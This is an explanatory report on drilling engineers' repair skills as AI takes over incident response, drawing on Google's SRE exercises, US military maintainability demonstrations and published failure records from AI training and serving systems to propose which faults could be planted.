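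Predicting what a failure will do is a different test from repairing it. Suppose ten machines can each answer 100 queries a second and users send 800 queries a second. Losing one machine leaves capacity for 900, so users should notice little. Losing three leaves capacity for 700, so 100 unanswered queries accumulate every second. After a minute, 6,000 are waiting, and a new query has to wait between eight and nine seconds. If impatient users then resend their queries, the load rises and the backlog grows faster. An engineer could repair the system by restarting the three machines without knowing any of this. Someone who predicts the sudden change between the first loss and the third shows some understanding of how the system works, and would probably be better prepared for a failure that restarting could not fix.

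The most relevant exercise for code that AI has written may be a class on reverse engineering a service without help from its owners. Instructors tell the students that everyone responsible for Google News went on a cruise in the Bermuda Triangle and has been silent for 30 days, so the students are now its reliability team and must keep it running. They follow a query from a web browser through Google's infrastructure and draw a diagram of the servers it reaches. Halfway through, the instructors challenge them to find another way into the system, which shows them that their first picture was too narrow. Afterwards, each student diagrams the system they will be responsible for, and a senior engineer checks the result.

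Paul Cowan, a Google engineer, describes a new colleague who used these methods to learn part of Google Maps. He thought her explanation of the system was probably more correct and useful than the talk he would have given, even though he had been on call for it for over five years. This is one anecdote, but it is encouraging for engineers who inherit code they did not write. People learning Google's systems have an advantage because its programs report which other programs they communicate with. These records can show that two components are connected, but may not show why.

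Google treats readiness to go on call as a sign that an engineer "knows enough and can figure out the rest". Some teams hold a kind of final exam. On others, the newcomer handles the alerts while an experienced engineer independently diagnoses the same incidents without changing anything. This gives a useful comparison of their diagnoses on real failures, with help available if the newcomer needs it. Google still says that no amount of training or hypothetical disaster will fully prepare someone for being on call.

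### Practice since AI took over routine incidents

Google is now moving much of this work to AI. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe AI Operator, a program meant to respond first to alerts, which has run on thousands of incidents. It investigates and chooses a mitigation. It can act alone on minor incidents, but a human must approve critical operations. If it cannot find the cause, it passes the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried.

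Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to try to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills cannot keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to set limits on AI agents and judge the agents' performance instead. There is a good case for this. Google is preparing for a fourfold increase in the volume of code changes, and people cannot respond by hand to four times as many problems. A company also does not need to preserve every skill that its engineers once had.

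But the new job depends partly on the old skills. Google evaluates AI Operator against examples of correct responses verified by human experts, who must be able to recognize a correct response. Engineers can also press a "Red Button" to halt all actions by AI agents during a catastrophic outage. They would then have to make the repairs themselves in the conditions where that is hardest.

Rollback may also become less useful. When dozens of changes follow one another quickly, returning to an earlier version may remove important repairs and security fixes along with the fault. Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose switching off the faulty feature or having AI write a correction instead. Both require first finding roughly where the fault is, so engineers without AI would have to diagnose faults more often than they do now.

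People outside Google have drawn a different conclusion about practice. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports a discussion organised by Uptime Labs, whose participants raised much the same worry about AI as Bainbridge did about automated plants. The article suggests companies may need to invest more in game days and simulations. Great Circle (2026) makes a similar argument about engineers who rarely troubleshoot by hand. These are practitioners' judgments, and neither piece supports them with measurements of engineers before and after they began using AI.

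Participants in the Uptime Labs discussion treat the number of incidents as the number of changes multiplied by the chance that a change causes a failure. Multiplying that by the share of incidents AI does not resolve gives the number left for people. Suppose a team handled 100 incidents a month before AI. If changes quadruple and each is half as likely to cause a failure, there will be 200 incidents a month. If AI resolves 90% of them, people will handle 20. The service then fails twice as often, but its engineers get a fifth as much practice, mostly on problems that AI could not solve.

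The discussion also covered research by others on engineers who use AI to diagnose failures. The engineers did substantially better with correct advice than without AI, but incorrect advice could make them significantly worse. A drill in which people use AI therefore measures the person and the model together. A second drill without the model would be needed to measure what the person can do alone.

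Drills without AI also have a practical use, because engineers at an AI laboratory could lose their AI assistant in the same fault they need to repair, as in the temperature example. Something like this happened at Google in 2017, when a fault logged millions of people out of their accounts. The teams responding had expected to coordinate through Google's own chat and video services, which depended on the same accounts. DiRT once uncovered a similar mistake when the organisers shut down a building that turned out to contain the company's paging system.

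No AI laboratory is known to have published a drill that tests whether its staff can repair its systems, with or without AI tools. The laboratories do employ people who know how such exercises work. Todd Underwood worked at Google for nearly 15 years and created its reliability organisation for machine learning, then set up a reliability team for research and training at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, according to Data Center Dynamics. In *SRE for AI and AI for SRE* (2025), Underwood discussed which operational tasks AI models already do well and where human expertise remains critical. Damion Yates helped establish reliability engineering at Google DeepMind for training runs that can halt entirely when one machine fails, according to Google SRE Prodcast's *The One With Damion Yates and Building AI systems* (2026). Laboratories may be running drills in private, as Google did with DiRT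 for about six years before it first spoke publicly about it in 2012.

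## What did the military learn from timing technicians on planted faults?

From about 1960, decades before Google ran its first disaster exercise, the US military made the companies that sold it radars, computers and other electronics prove that technicians could repair the equipment quickly. In a test called a maintainability demonstration, testers put faults into the equipment and timed the repairs.

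The military timed technicians to test the equipment. It used technicians with ordinary training, and if they took too long, the manufacturer had to improve the design or the manuals. Engineers also compared the demonstrations with records of real failures, which took much longer to repair. An AI company would be testing its people instead, but it would face the same problems of choosing fair faults and deciding how many to plant.

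Cunningham's *Maintainability Demonstration Results and Experience* (1967) traces the requirement to an Air Force specification of June 1959. According to Mazzola's *Maintainability Demonstration* (1967), each service eventually published its own version, and contractors had to learn them all. The procedure is easiest to follow in a later standard for all the services, MIL-STD-471A, *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 1973).

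### Planting a fault fairly

Under MIL-STD-471A, testers use natural failures if enough will occur during the test. Otherwise, they may install a faulty part, misalign something, disconnect a lead or short-circuit a component. They first check that the equipment works normally, so the technician faces only the planted fault. The technician must not see them insert it. A defective part has to look like one that failed in use, and the testers install it just as the original was. They also hide spare parts and tools, because a technician who sees a new power supply on the bench can guess what is broken. A planted software fault would need similar care, since engineers can often look up who last changed a file and when.

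Observers time each part of the repair separately. They record delays, such as fetching a tool from elsewhere, but normally don't count them against the equipment. They don't count technicians' mistakes either, unless the manuals, the manufacturer's training or the design caused them. If a manual is inadequate, the testers discard the time, have the manual corrected and repeat the task, though the fault is no longer a surprise if the same technician repeats it.

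These exclusions are reasonable when a manufacturer's contract depends on the result. In a test of people, they would lose some of the best evidence, because mistakes show what an engineer misunderstands and working with a bad manual is part of the skill.

### Choosing the faults

A tester who picks faults by hand may favour those that are easy to insert. MIL-STD-471A is designed to make the planted faults resemble the failures the equipment will have in use.

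The manufacturer divides the equipment into major units and lists each unit's repair tasks with their expected times. It then groups tasks that involve similar actions and take similar times. The longest time in a group may exceed the shortest by at most 50%, so a 20-minute task can share a group with a 30-minute task but not with a 35-minute one. The actions must also be similar because two tasks can take about the same time even when one is mostly diagnosis and the other is mostly reaching the part.

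Next, the manufacturer works out how often each group's tasks will arise. For each kind of part, it multiplies the failure rate by the number of such parts and by the fraction of the time they run. For example, if a part fails 20 times per million hours and the equipment contains two of them, which run half the time, they contribute 20 × 2 × 0.5 = 20 failures per million hours. The manufacturer adds up these products to get the group's failure rate, then divides it by the total for all groups to get the group's share of failures.

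The Department of Defense uses a radar to illustrate how repair tasks are chosen. The chosen test requires 50 tasks, and the manufacturer prepares a pool of at least four times as many, here 200. The manufacturer gives each group of tasks places in the pool in proportion to its share of failures, then fills those places at random from the group. A group with 17.7% of failures gets 0.177 × 200 ≈ 35 places. The testers then draw the 50 tasks from the pool in the same proportions, so this group supplies 0.177 × 50 = 8.85 tasks, rounded to 9. They draw the tasks only immediately before the demonstration, which presumably keeps the manufacturer from rehearsing those 50 with its technicians. Several failures can lead to the same task, such as replacing an amplifier, so the testers use random numbers to choose one of those failures, again weighted by how often each occurs.

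This method represents common failures well, but rare ones nearly disappear. A group with 1.6% of the radar's failures gets 0.8 of a task, which rounds up to one. A group with 0.5% would get a quarter of a task, and the testers would probably leave it out. Weighting by frequency also doesn't account for Bainbridge's unknown faults, which aren't on the list. Even with a good list of possible faults, an AI company would struggle to estimate the weights, because its engineers change the code so often that last year's failure rates may be a poor guide to this year's.

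### How many repairs to time

Repair times vary so much that good equipment can fail a short test and bad equipment can pass. MIL-STD-471A offers several statistical tests to limit both errors. Test Method 1 concerns the mean repair time. In the standard's example, the military wants a mean of μ₀ = 30 minutes and will tolerate at most μ₁ = 45 minutes. The example allows a 5% chance of rejecting equipment whose true mean is 30 minutes (the *producer's risk*, α) and a 5% chance of accepting equipment whose true mean is 45 minutes (the *consumer's risk*, β).

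One version of the test assumes that repair times are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most repairs are then fairly short, but a few are very long. The Department of Defense cites extensive field data to justify this assumption. Testers estimate the variance of the logarithms, σ², beforehand from similar equipment. If the mean repair time is 30 minutes and σ² is 0.6, half of all repairs take less than about 22 minutes, and one in twenty takes more than about 79.

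For lognormal times with mean μ, the average of n repairs has a standard deviation of μ√((e^σ² − 1)/n). The testers need a pass mark C that is far enough above 30 to protect the producer and far enough below 45 to protect the consumer:

C = μ₀ + z_α μ₀ √((e^σ² − 1)/n) = μ₁ − z_β μ₁ √((e^σ² − 1)/n)

Here z_α and z_β are the numbers of standard deviations that leave probabilities of α and β in the tail of a bell curve. For 5%, both are 1.65. Solving for n gives the sample size:

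n = (z_α μ₀ + z_β μ₁)² (e^σ² − 1) / (μ₁ − μ₀)²

With σ² = 0.6, this is (49.5 + 74.25)² × 0.822 / 15² ≈ 56 repairs, and the pass mark is about 36 minutes. Equipment with a true mean repair time of 40 minutes, which is within the tolerable limit, would pass only 21% of the time.

The number of repairs testers must time depends heavily on how much repair times vary. The standard reports average values of σ², a measure of that variation, between 0.5 and 1.3 in earlier data. The formula requires 45 repairs at the lower value and 182 at the higher one. Testers must time at least 30 even if the formula gives a smaller number, because the method relies on the average of many repair times following a bell curve.

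Checking for slow repairs takes more work than checking the mean. In another of the standard's examples, testers need 187 tasks to tell whether technicians complete 95% of repairs within 1.5 hours or within 2 hours, with both risks at 10% and σ² = 1.

A test of this size would be inconvenient for an AI company. Fifty-six repairs averaging half an hour would take one engineer 28 hours, most of a working week, not counting the time to plant the faults. The company could spread the repairs over a team, but it would then learn the team's average and little about any one member.

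The formula also accounts only for random error. If planted faults are easier to fix than real ones, timing more of them will make the estimate more precise, but it will still understate how long real repairs take.

### Demonstrations and real repairs

By 1967 contractors had run many demonstrations under the Air Force specification. *Results of Eleven Separate Maintainability Demonstrations* (Rigby, 1967) describes 11 of them, in which testers planted a total of 419 faults in electronic equipment at five operating ground sites and recorded how long technicians took to diagnose and correct each one.

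Cunningham reports on 16 more, which the electronics company Philco-Ford had run since 1961. They too used equipment installed in its final location. Most of it stood indoors in racks that technicians could reach easily, and they could usually repair it by replacing a whole circuit board or similar unit. The testers inserted one fault at a time and checked that it produced the expected symptoms. They then told the maintenance team that something had failed, or just asked them to check the equipment. The clock started when the team entered the area and stopped when the equipment was back in service.

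These were careful tests in realistic places, but a demonstration alone cannot show how long the same technicians would take to repair a real failure. *Reliability and Maintainability Case Histories* (Coppola and Daveau, 1967) compared demonstrated, predicted and field repair times for 11 pieces of equipment: five data processors, two radars and four display consoles. For each piece, the mean time to repair in the demonstration was shorter than engineers had predicted, and the predictions were already far shorter than repair times in the field. A repair predicted to take 30 minutes might, for example, take 20 in the demonstration and 90 in service.

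Chance is an unlikely explanation. If a demonstration were equally likely to come out above or below the prediction, all 11 would fall below it about once in 2,000 tries. The engineers also tended to overestimate how often the equipment would fail, so they were not optimistic about everything. Coppola and Daveau blamed the practice of simulating failures.

Later data also show repairs taking longer in the field than in the laboratory. *Maintainability Prediction Revisited* (Wohl, 1982) analysed several thousand repairs of electronic equipment. *Lower Level Repair Can Easily Fail Due to High Complexity* (Jones, 2020) summarises the results, which date from the 1960s. Average repair times ranged from 2 to 25 minutes in the laboratory and from 2 to 6 hours in the field. Differences in equipment could explain some of the gap, but the same equipment also took longer to repair in the field.

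The distribution of repair times also differed. Laboratory times were roughly exponential, meaning the chance of finishing in the next minute stays the same however long the technician has been working. In the field, repairs that took more than an hour or so tended to drag on. In one representative set of field data, technicians finished 54% of repairs within an hour and 92% within ten hours, leaving 8% unfinished. If the times had been exponential with the same 54% finished in the first hour, only about one repair in 2,400 (0.46¹⁰) would have been unfinished after ten hours.

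With such a long tail, the 56 repairs calculated earlier would be far too few. A lognormal curve through those two field figures has a σ² of about 3.1, which would raise the number required by the Test Method 1 formula to nearly 1,500. The mean would also depend mostly on a few very long repairs, which a short test could easily miss.

The field records may also be unreliable. The British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems warns in its chapter *Maintainability Demonstration* that staff under operational pressure may record repairs badly. But Wohl compared active repair times, so waiting for parts should not account for the gap. Slower working conditions explain some of it, since a single diagnostic test typically took 15 to 30 minutes in the field and 2 to 8 minutes in the laboratory. They do not explain the long tail, because making every step take four times as long would make every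 repair take four times as long without changing the shape of the distribution.

Wohl proposed that diagnosis slows down because technicians start with the easiest and most informative tests, then find it harder to make sense of the results as they accumulate. In Wohl's model, if the first test takes time t₀, the nth takes t₀/aⁿ⁻¹, where a is at most 1. The laboratory data fitted a = 1, so every test took as long as the first. For the field data, a averaged 0.867, which makes each test about 15% longer than the one before. If the first takes 20 minutes, the tenth takes about 72.

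The model also measures complexity by I, the average number of parts directly connected to any one part. Highly connected equipment takes more tests to diagnose. When I exceeds 1/(1 − a), which is about 7.5 for the field average, test length grows faster than the chance of needing another test falls, and the expected repair time becomes infinite. In practice, technicians would never finish some repairs.

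This model's estimates correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the measured averages for 12 kinds of equipment. But Wohl had chosen the model's parameters to fit data from the same equipment, so the correlation is only limited support for the model, and he said that its assumptions needed further testing. The evidence for the long tail is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

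### Why planted faults may be easier

The simplest explanation is that testers can plant only failures they can imagine, and technicians can usually diagnose those by routine. Jones, who diagnosed faults in missile electronics in the 1960s, describes failures that testers would not think to plant, such as solder that flows under a circuit board and joins two points that should be separate, spilled coffee that does the same, and a connection that opens and closes as the temperature changes.

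A planted fault often removes or breaks a part shown in the circuit diagram, and the technician can still reason from the rest of the diagram. A drop of solder adds a connection that the diagram does not show, so reasoning from the diagram misleads the technician. Jones also cites research finding that people are slow to accept evidence that contradicts their current theory of a fault. Software can fail similarly when every component works as documented but two of them interact in a way that nobody intended.

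Test rules can make the faults even cleaner. The equipment specification MIL-D-81347C, in *Repair Time Measurements*, calls for 100 simulated failures, one at a time, mostly produced by substituting modules that the testers know to be defective. Each must be a single "solid" malfunction, which presumably means one that is not intermittent. A technician who knows these rules can stop looking after finding one fault and can rely on the symptom to persist, but neither is safe in the field.

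Testers also have to reject some faults. MIL-STD-471A forbids installing a faulty part if normal procedures could then cause extensive damage. Philco-Ford's testers checked for the expected symptoms before calling the technicians, so they would probably have rejected a fault with no symptoms or baffling ones. Google's simulated packet loss, which nobody noticed, showed why testers need some check of this kind. At an AI company, however, checking for symptoms would tend to screen out silent faults, which may be the ones its engineers most need to practise finding. The organisers could instead confirm the damage with a measurement that the engineers do not see.

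None of these comparisons isolates the difficulty of the faults. Technicians in a demonstration know they are being timed and have the right tools to hand, and the manufacturer has good reason to prepare the equipment well. A better experiment would use field records to find the faults that took longest to repair, then reproduce them for technicians under test conditions. The repairs would still take hours if the faults themselves were hard to fix, but only minutes if field conditions had caused the delays. The British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems agrees with MIL-STD-471A that natural failures are the most realistic test, and says testers induce faults because contracts leave too little time to wait for enough real ones.

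The gap matters less if a company only wants to compare people. It could give the same planted faults to engineers who work with AI every day and to engineers who don't. A clear difference between the groups would be informative even if neither group's times predicted real repairs. Similar results would be harder to interpret, because the groups could do equally well on routine faults but very differently on rare ones.

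### When a program finds the fault

Under MIL-D-81347C, a diagnostic program is the primary means of detecting and locating faults. Timing starts only after the program has finished, and covers the technician's final isolation of the fault, the repair and the check that the equipment works. If the program takes ten minutes to narrow a fault down to three modules, and the technician takes another five to find and replace the bad one, *Repair Time Measurements* counts only the technician's five minutes.

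That was a sensible way to test equipment that technicians would always repair with the program's help. But like a drill in which engineers use AI, it measured people together with their tool, and the time recorded might not reflect most of the diagnosis. A technician who understood the circuits well and one who simply followed the program's output could get the same score.

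## Which faults could be planted in AI training and serving systems?

The military's testers drew their faults from lists of parts and how often each failed. AI companies keep similar records, and a few have published theirs, mostly for training systems. Most of the recorded failures are crashes that software can already handle. The failures that would best test engineers' understanding are rarer, and many don't cause a crash.

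### What fails in practice

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 GPUs (the chips most companies use for training) over 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of one interruption every 2.78 hours, or about 470 in total. If people had needed an hour to deal with each one, the GPUs would have been idle more than a third of the time.

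ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published a much more detailed record of its failures. Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. About 72% were explicit failures, which produce an error message or point to a faulty machine. Half of these explicit failures were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Another 11% of incidents were implicit failures, in which a job hangs, slows down or starts to produce NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0). In the remaining 17%, engineers stopped a job on purpose to change its code or data.

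Software typically detects an explicit failure within about a minute and locates its source in 2 to 15 minutes. Implicit failures can take much longer. ByteDance's engineers took more than an hour and a half to diagnose one hang by hand, and they needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines whose GPUs were silently miscalculating. If a tester drew 50 faults in proportion to these failure rates, as the military did, about 43 would be explicit failures and six would be hangs. NaN errors, which are among the hardest to trace, would probably not appear.

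An older record from Google also suggests that testers should plant other faults besides machine-learning mistakes. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the outages had little to do with machine learning and came more from the difficulty of running one program across many computers, which is also what Google's disaster exercises test.

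GPUs can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which presents data from ByteDance, reports that some of these GPUs go wrong only on particular training data, and that the standard protections against memory errors and overheating miss the problem. ByteDance built a diagnostic system that replays the exact job and data that triggered the failure, and it has dealt with 40 such incidents. These incidents are rare compared with CUDA errors, which number in the thousands, but one corrupted gradient can spread to every copy of the model.

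Failures in a repair test can usefully be sorted by what people must do to fix them. Software recovers from some crashes automatically, but a person has to diagnose others. Some training faults damage the model without causing a crash, and some serving faults only make the answers worse.

### Crashes that software recovers from by itself

Killing a machine is the easiest fault to plant, and it is the weakest test of whether people can repair the system. PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* describes a demonstration of recovery software for PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models. The software's developers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 300 GPUs, arranged in 30 groups that each held a full copy of the model. In one run, they cancelled a group's job every 60 seconds, causing 1,100 failures in about 19 hours. In another, they caused 1,015 failures at random intervals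 averaging 15 seconds.

When a group disappeared, the others discarded the interrupted training step and continued without that group. A short script checked for missing groups every five seconds and restarted them, and each returning group copied the current parameters from a healthy one. Steps took about 11 seconds and a failure occurred every 60, so about five steps in six, or 83%, should have been completed, and 82% were. In the harsher run, only about 30% of the steps that PyTorch counted succeeded, but the model still improved.

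Like Chaos Monkey's shutdowns, these 2,000 failures tested the software and not the engineers. People do seem to have dealt with one fault that nobody planted, a bad machine in the cluster at the start. The team shrank the job to 25 machines until it had a replacement.

A tester could turn this into a test of people by disabling the restart script and making the newest checkpoint unreadable. When a machine fails, the job stops. The engineer has to find the last usable checkpoint, make sure that the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data all come from the same step, and restart on the remaining machines. The test needs only two machines, or two processes on one machine.

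Engineers now have few occasions to learn this at work. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes software for training on a cluster of about 2,000 new and rather unreliable AI chips. The cluster recovered from 43% of hardware failures without human help in March 2025, and from 98% by July. The average time to get a job running again fell from two and a half hours, when operators did all the work, to less than ten minutes.

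### Crashes that need judgment

Some crashes look the same but need different repairs. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, during one month of ByteDance's large training jobs. Engineers' own code caused 41, and infrastructure faults, which can include a broken memory chip, caused the other 21. Replacing the machine fixes a broken chip but leaves a bug in the code, while rolling back the code can remove the bug but doesn't fix the chip.

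A tester could plant the software version of this fault on a single GPU. For example, if a routine assumes that no text is longer than 4,096 tokens, the tester could put a longer one in the training data. The job crashes when it reaches that text. If the engineer restarts it from a checkpoint, it crashes again at the same place, whichever machine it runs on, which strongly suggests that the machine is not the cause. The correct repair is to make the routine handle long texts, because deleting this one only postpones the crash until the job reaches another.

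The tester could then make one machine crash with the same error message whatever data it processes. This time, the right response is to replace the machine. Engineers who have seen both versions can't pass by memorizing a single fix for that message.

ByteDance's software often gets a job running again without finding the cause of the failure. It replaces suspect machines, restarts the job or rolls back recent code, then checks whether the crash returns. If a job hangs and the software cannot identify the faulty machine, it may replace a group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. This is sensible when thousands of GPUs are idle, and engineers can examine the suspect code or machines later. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, replacing machines based on live checks resolved 33% of failures, restarting resolved 23% and rolling back resolved 9%.

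About 1% of failures in those jobs needed a more elaborate search for the faulty machine. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in which two rounds of testing replace 24 separate tests. The software first divides the machines into six groups of four neighbours, and each group replays a small version of the training job. If the group with machines 12 to 15 produces the error, the software regroups all the machines by their remainder when divided by six, which puts machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 together. If that group also produces the error, machine 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both groups.

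The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the error recurs. *SDCs in the Wild* shows that the second assumption can fail, because some GPUs make mistakes only on particular data. An engineer who understands this would insist on replaying the original data. A drill could test that understanding on simulated machines, one of which miscalculates only on a certain batch. The drill would cost almost nothing, but it would not reproduce the pressure of having thousands of idle GPUs.

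AI has begun to do this kind of diagnosis too. In July 2025, a job on 2,048 chips in Microsoft's cluster stopped because many of them were reporting NaN. *SIGMA* describes how AI agents investigated. One proposed possible causes, another wrote code to compare measurements across machines, and a third judged whether the evidence was good enough. They narrowed the search to seven machines and then to one, and isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis. At the time of the paper, the agents were still working offline to help engineers, so the rise in automatic recovery came mostly from simpler, rule-based software.

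An engineer who hands a crash to such a system, as in Anthropic's debugging-flag incident, skips the hardest part, which is deciding what to suspect and how to check it. Engineers would therefore need to do drills on such crashes without the system's help.

Repair tools can also create faults. In one ByteDance job, training slowed down after a diagnostic program accidentally removed a setting that held the GPUs' clock speed constant. A tester could plant this fault on one machine by having a routine health check change the same setting. The engineer would have to notice that the slowdown began after the check and restore the setting. This would be a good test of whether people can doubt a tool they normally rely on.

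### Silent training faults

Faults that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. For part of that time, copies of some parameters that should have been identical diverged across GPUs, while the loss looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team took ten days to notice the problem and another four to diagnose and fix it. The checkpoints saved in the meantime were invalid.

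Two copies of a model are enough to produce this fault. Suppose a parameter equals 1 in both copies and the learning rate is 0.01. On one batch, the first copy computes a gradient of 1 and the second a gradient of 3. Normally they average these to 2, and the update θ ← θ − ηg sets both parameters to 0.98. If the tester removes the averaging for the layer containing this parameter, it becomes 0.99 in the first copy and 0.97 in the second. Each copy is still learning from real text, so the loss keeps falling while the copies drift further apart.

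To repair this, the engineer has to restore the averaging and return to a checkpoint from before the copies diverged. Correcting the code but continuing from the latest checkpoint stops the damage from growing without undoing it, so the score should depend on the state of the model as well as the code. Two processes on one ordinary computer are enough to show the fault, so a company could repeat the exercise cheaply with many people.

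Jiang and colleagues built a program called TrainCheck to catch such errors early. It records what happens inside training runs known to be healthy, infers rules that their function calls and variables obey, and checks those rules during new runs. A rule might be that two copies of a parameter are equal after every update. The researchers first studied 88 real silent errors, many of which had precise causes that somebody could act on. To test TrainCheck, they reproduced 20 real errors with diverse causes. It detected 18 of them within one training iteration, whereas existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). It also found six previously unreported bugs in popular training libraries.

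The comparison suggests that ordinary monitoring gives engineers little chance to notice many silent errors, however skilled they are. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) similarly criticize current practice for relying on coarse, noisy signals sampled only occasionally. A company that wants to test detection should let engineers choose what to measure. If it gives them only a graph of the loss, they may fail because the graph contains no sign of the fault.

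The organisers could still run TrainCheck, out of the participants' sight, to confirm that a planted fault has done some damage.

Some silent training faults are much harder to plant because they don't appear in small models. *SIGMA* lists three failures from Microsoft's cluster:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic bug in the attention code, which relates the tokens of a text to one another | 4 days | 0.03 days |
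| Unsuitable settings for the share of the model active at once and for weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Unsuitable starting values for the parameters in the feed-forward layers | 14 days | 15 days |

A small exercise could include the attention bug, because an engineer can compare the faulty routine with a slower, trusted one on a few numbers. Design faults in a large model take more computing to reproduce. *SIGMA* describes one run whose instability became visible only after 25,000 steps and whose cause does not affect smaller models. A tester would need a large cluster for weeks to plant that fault convincingly.

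Testers could instead show engineers the records of an old run, which uses no GPUs. In the successful models that Microsoft's team examined, the average size of certain parameters generally increased from the first layers to the last. In a model that later collapsed, the middle layers had much smaller parameters than the layers on either side. The team could see this after 6,000 steps, but the loss did not collapse until about 30,000. A tester could give engineers the measurements from the first 6,000 steps and ask whether to continue the run. The engineers would have to make a prediction, much as in Google's exercise of damaging a search cluster step by step. The test wouldn't show whether they could choose good starting values for a new model.

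The diagnosis times also make it hard to fit such faults into a short exercise. If experts needed 4 to 14 days to diagnose a real failure, most people would fail an equivalent test that lasted an afternoon, including some who could have found the cause eventually. A tester could shorten the task by telling participants which part of the system to examine, but the exercise would then not test their ability to narrow the search, which is much of the skill.

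### Silent losses of quality in serving

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually full account of silent faults in a serving stack. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse, while users still received replies as normal.

One bug sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the misrouting much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had a much worse experience than others. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on all platforms two weeks later.

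On 25 August, a faulty configuration on one type of chip began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic rolled the configuration back on 2 September.

The remaining bug had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. They later found the cause, which was that some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

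Dropping a single token from the model's options can greatly change its answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, removing the first raises the others to 0.60 and 0.40. The model must then choose one of two tokens that it would normally choose only 10% of the time between them. If the next tokens are chosen normally, though, the model may return to a sensible answer.

That was one reason the bugs took weeks to find. Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.16 percentage points. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, far too large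 to reveal that drop. The company would need about 250,000 questions for the drop to be twice the standard error. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, which 1,000 questions would probably reveal. These scores are invented, but they show how a bug could stay hidden for weeks and then seem to appear suddenly when a traffic change made it worse.

An evaluation sent straight to a healthy server cannot reveal a routing error. After the incident, Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

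The bugs were harder to diagnose because they overlapped. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. For privacy reasons, engineers also had limited access to users' conversations and could not always study the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine. The compiler bug, a fault in the program that translates Anthropic's code for the chips, came and went depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

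A tester could plant a simple version of the compiler bug on one machine with a small model, for example by making the sampling code drop the top token in one reply out of a hundred. The correct repair is to restore the sampling rule and confirm over many samples that the chosen tokens match the model's probabilities. Reproducing the compiler bug itself would require the right chip, compiler and batch size. Imitating the routing bug would require at least two servers.

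The history of the workaround suggests a more interesting exercise, in which a tester puts a faulty routine behind a workaround, removes the workaround during a clean-up that looks sensible, and then asks engineers to explain why the answers have got worse. Restoring the workaround would mitigate the problem, but correcting it would mean replacing the faulty routine. Anthropic did both, first rolling back the change and then switching to an exact method. It also rolled back the change on Sonnet 4, where it had never been able to reproduce the bug. That was a reasonable precaution, but nobody could have used it to verify the diagnosis.

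### Do the planted faults resemble real ones?

Researchers also plant faults to test debugging tools for deep learning, and their lists can be reused in exercises. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types, including a wrong learning rate, a missing layer, a wrong loss function and badly prepared data. Most come from a tool whose developers based its artificial faults on a survey of real ones, and the paper's benchmark combines planted faults with reproductions of real faults. The list is therefore fairly realistic for someone writing a small model.

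The 16 fault types are less realistic for a company training a large model. Almost all of them concern the design of a single model or its settings. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models before training, places most of the real errors in the TrainCheck evaluation in distributed training, compilers and underlying libraries. A company could test its staff on all 16 types without testing them on faults in communication between machines.

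Compilers have received particularly little attention. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) says that earlier studies of silent errors focused on users' own programs and on deep-learning libraries. Anthropic's experience shows that a compiler fault can affect a live service for days. Such faults are hard to plant because engineers do not usually write compilers and may not think of breaking one.

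The most direct way to make a test realistic is to reproduce real failures, as Jiang and colleagues did. A company could put a bug from its own history back into a copy of its current code. The test would then depend less on the tester's imagination, but the company can reproduce only failures it eventually understood, and it has no record of faults it never noticed. Participants may also remember a famous incident, so the tester would have to change the details or choose people who joined later.

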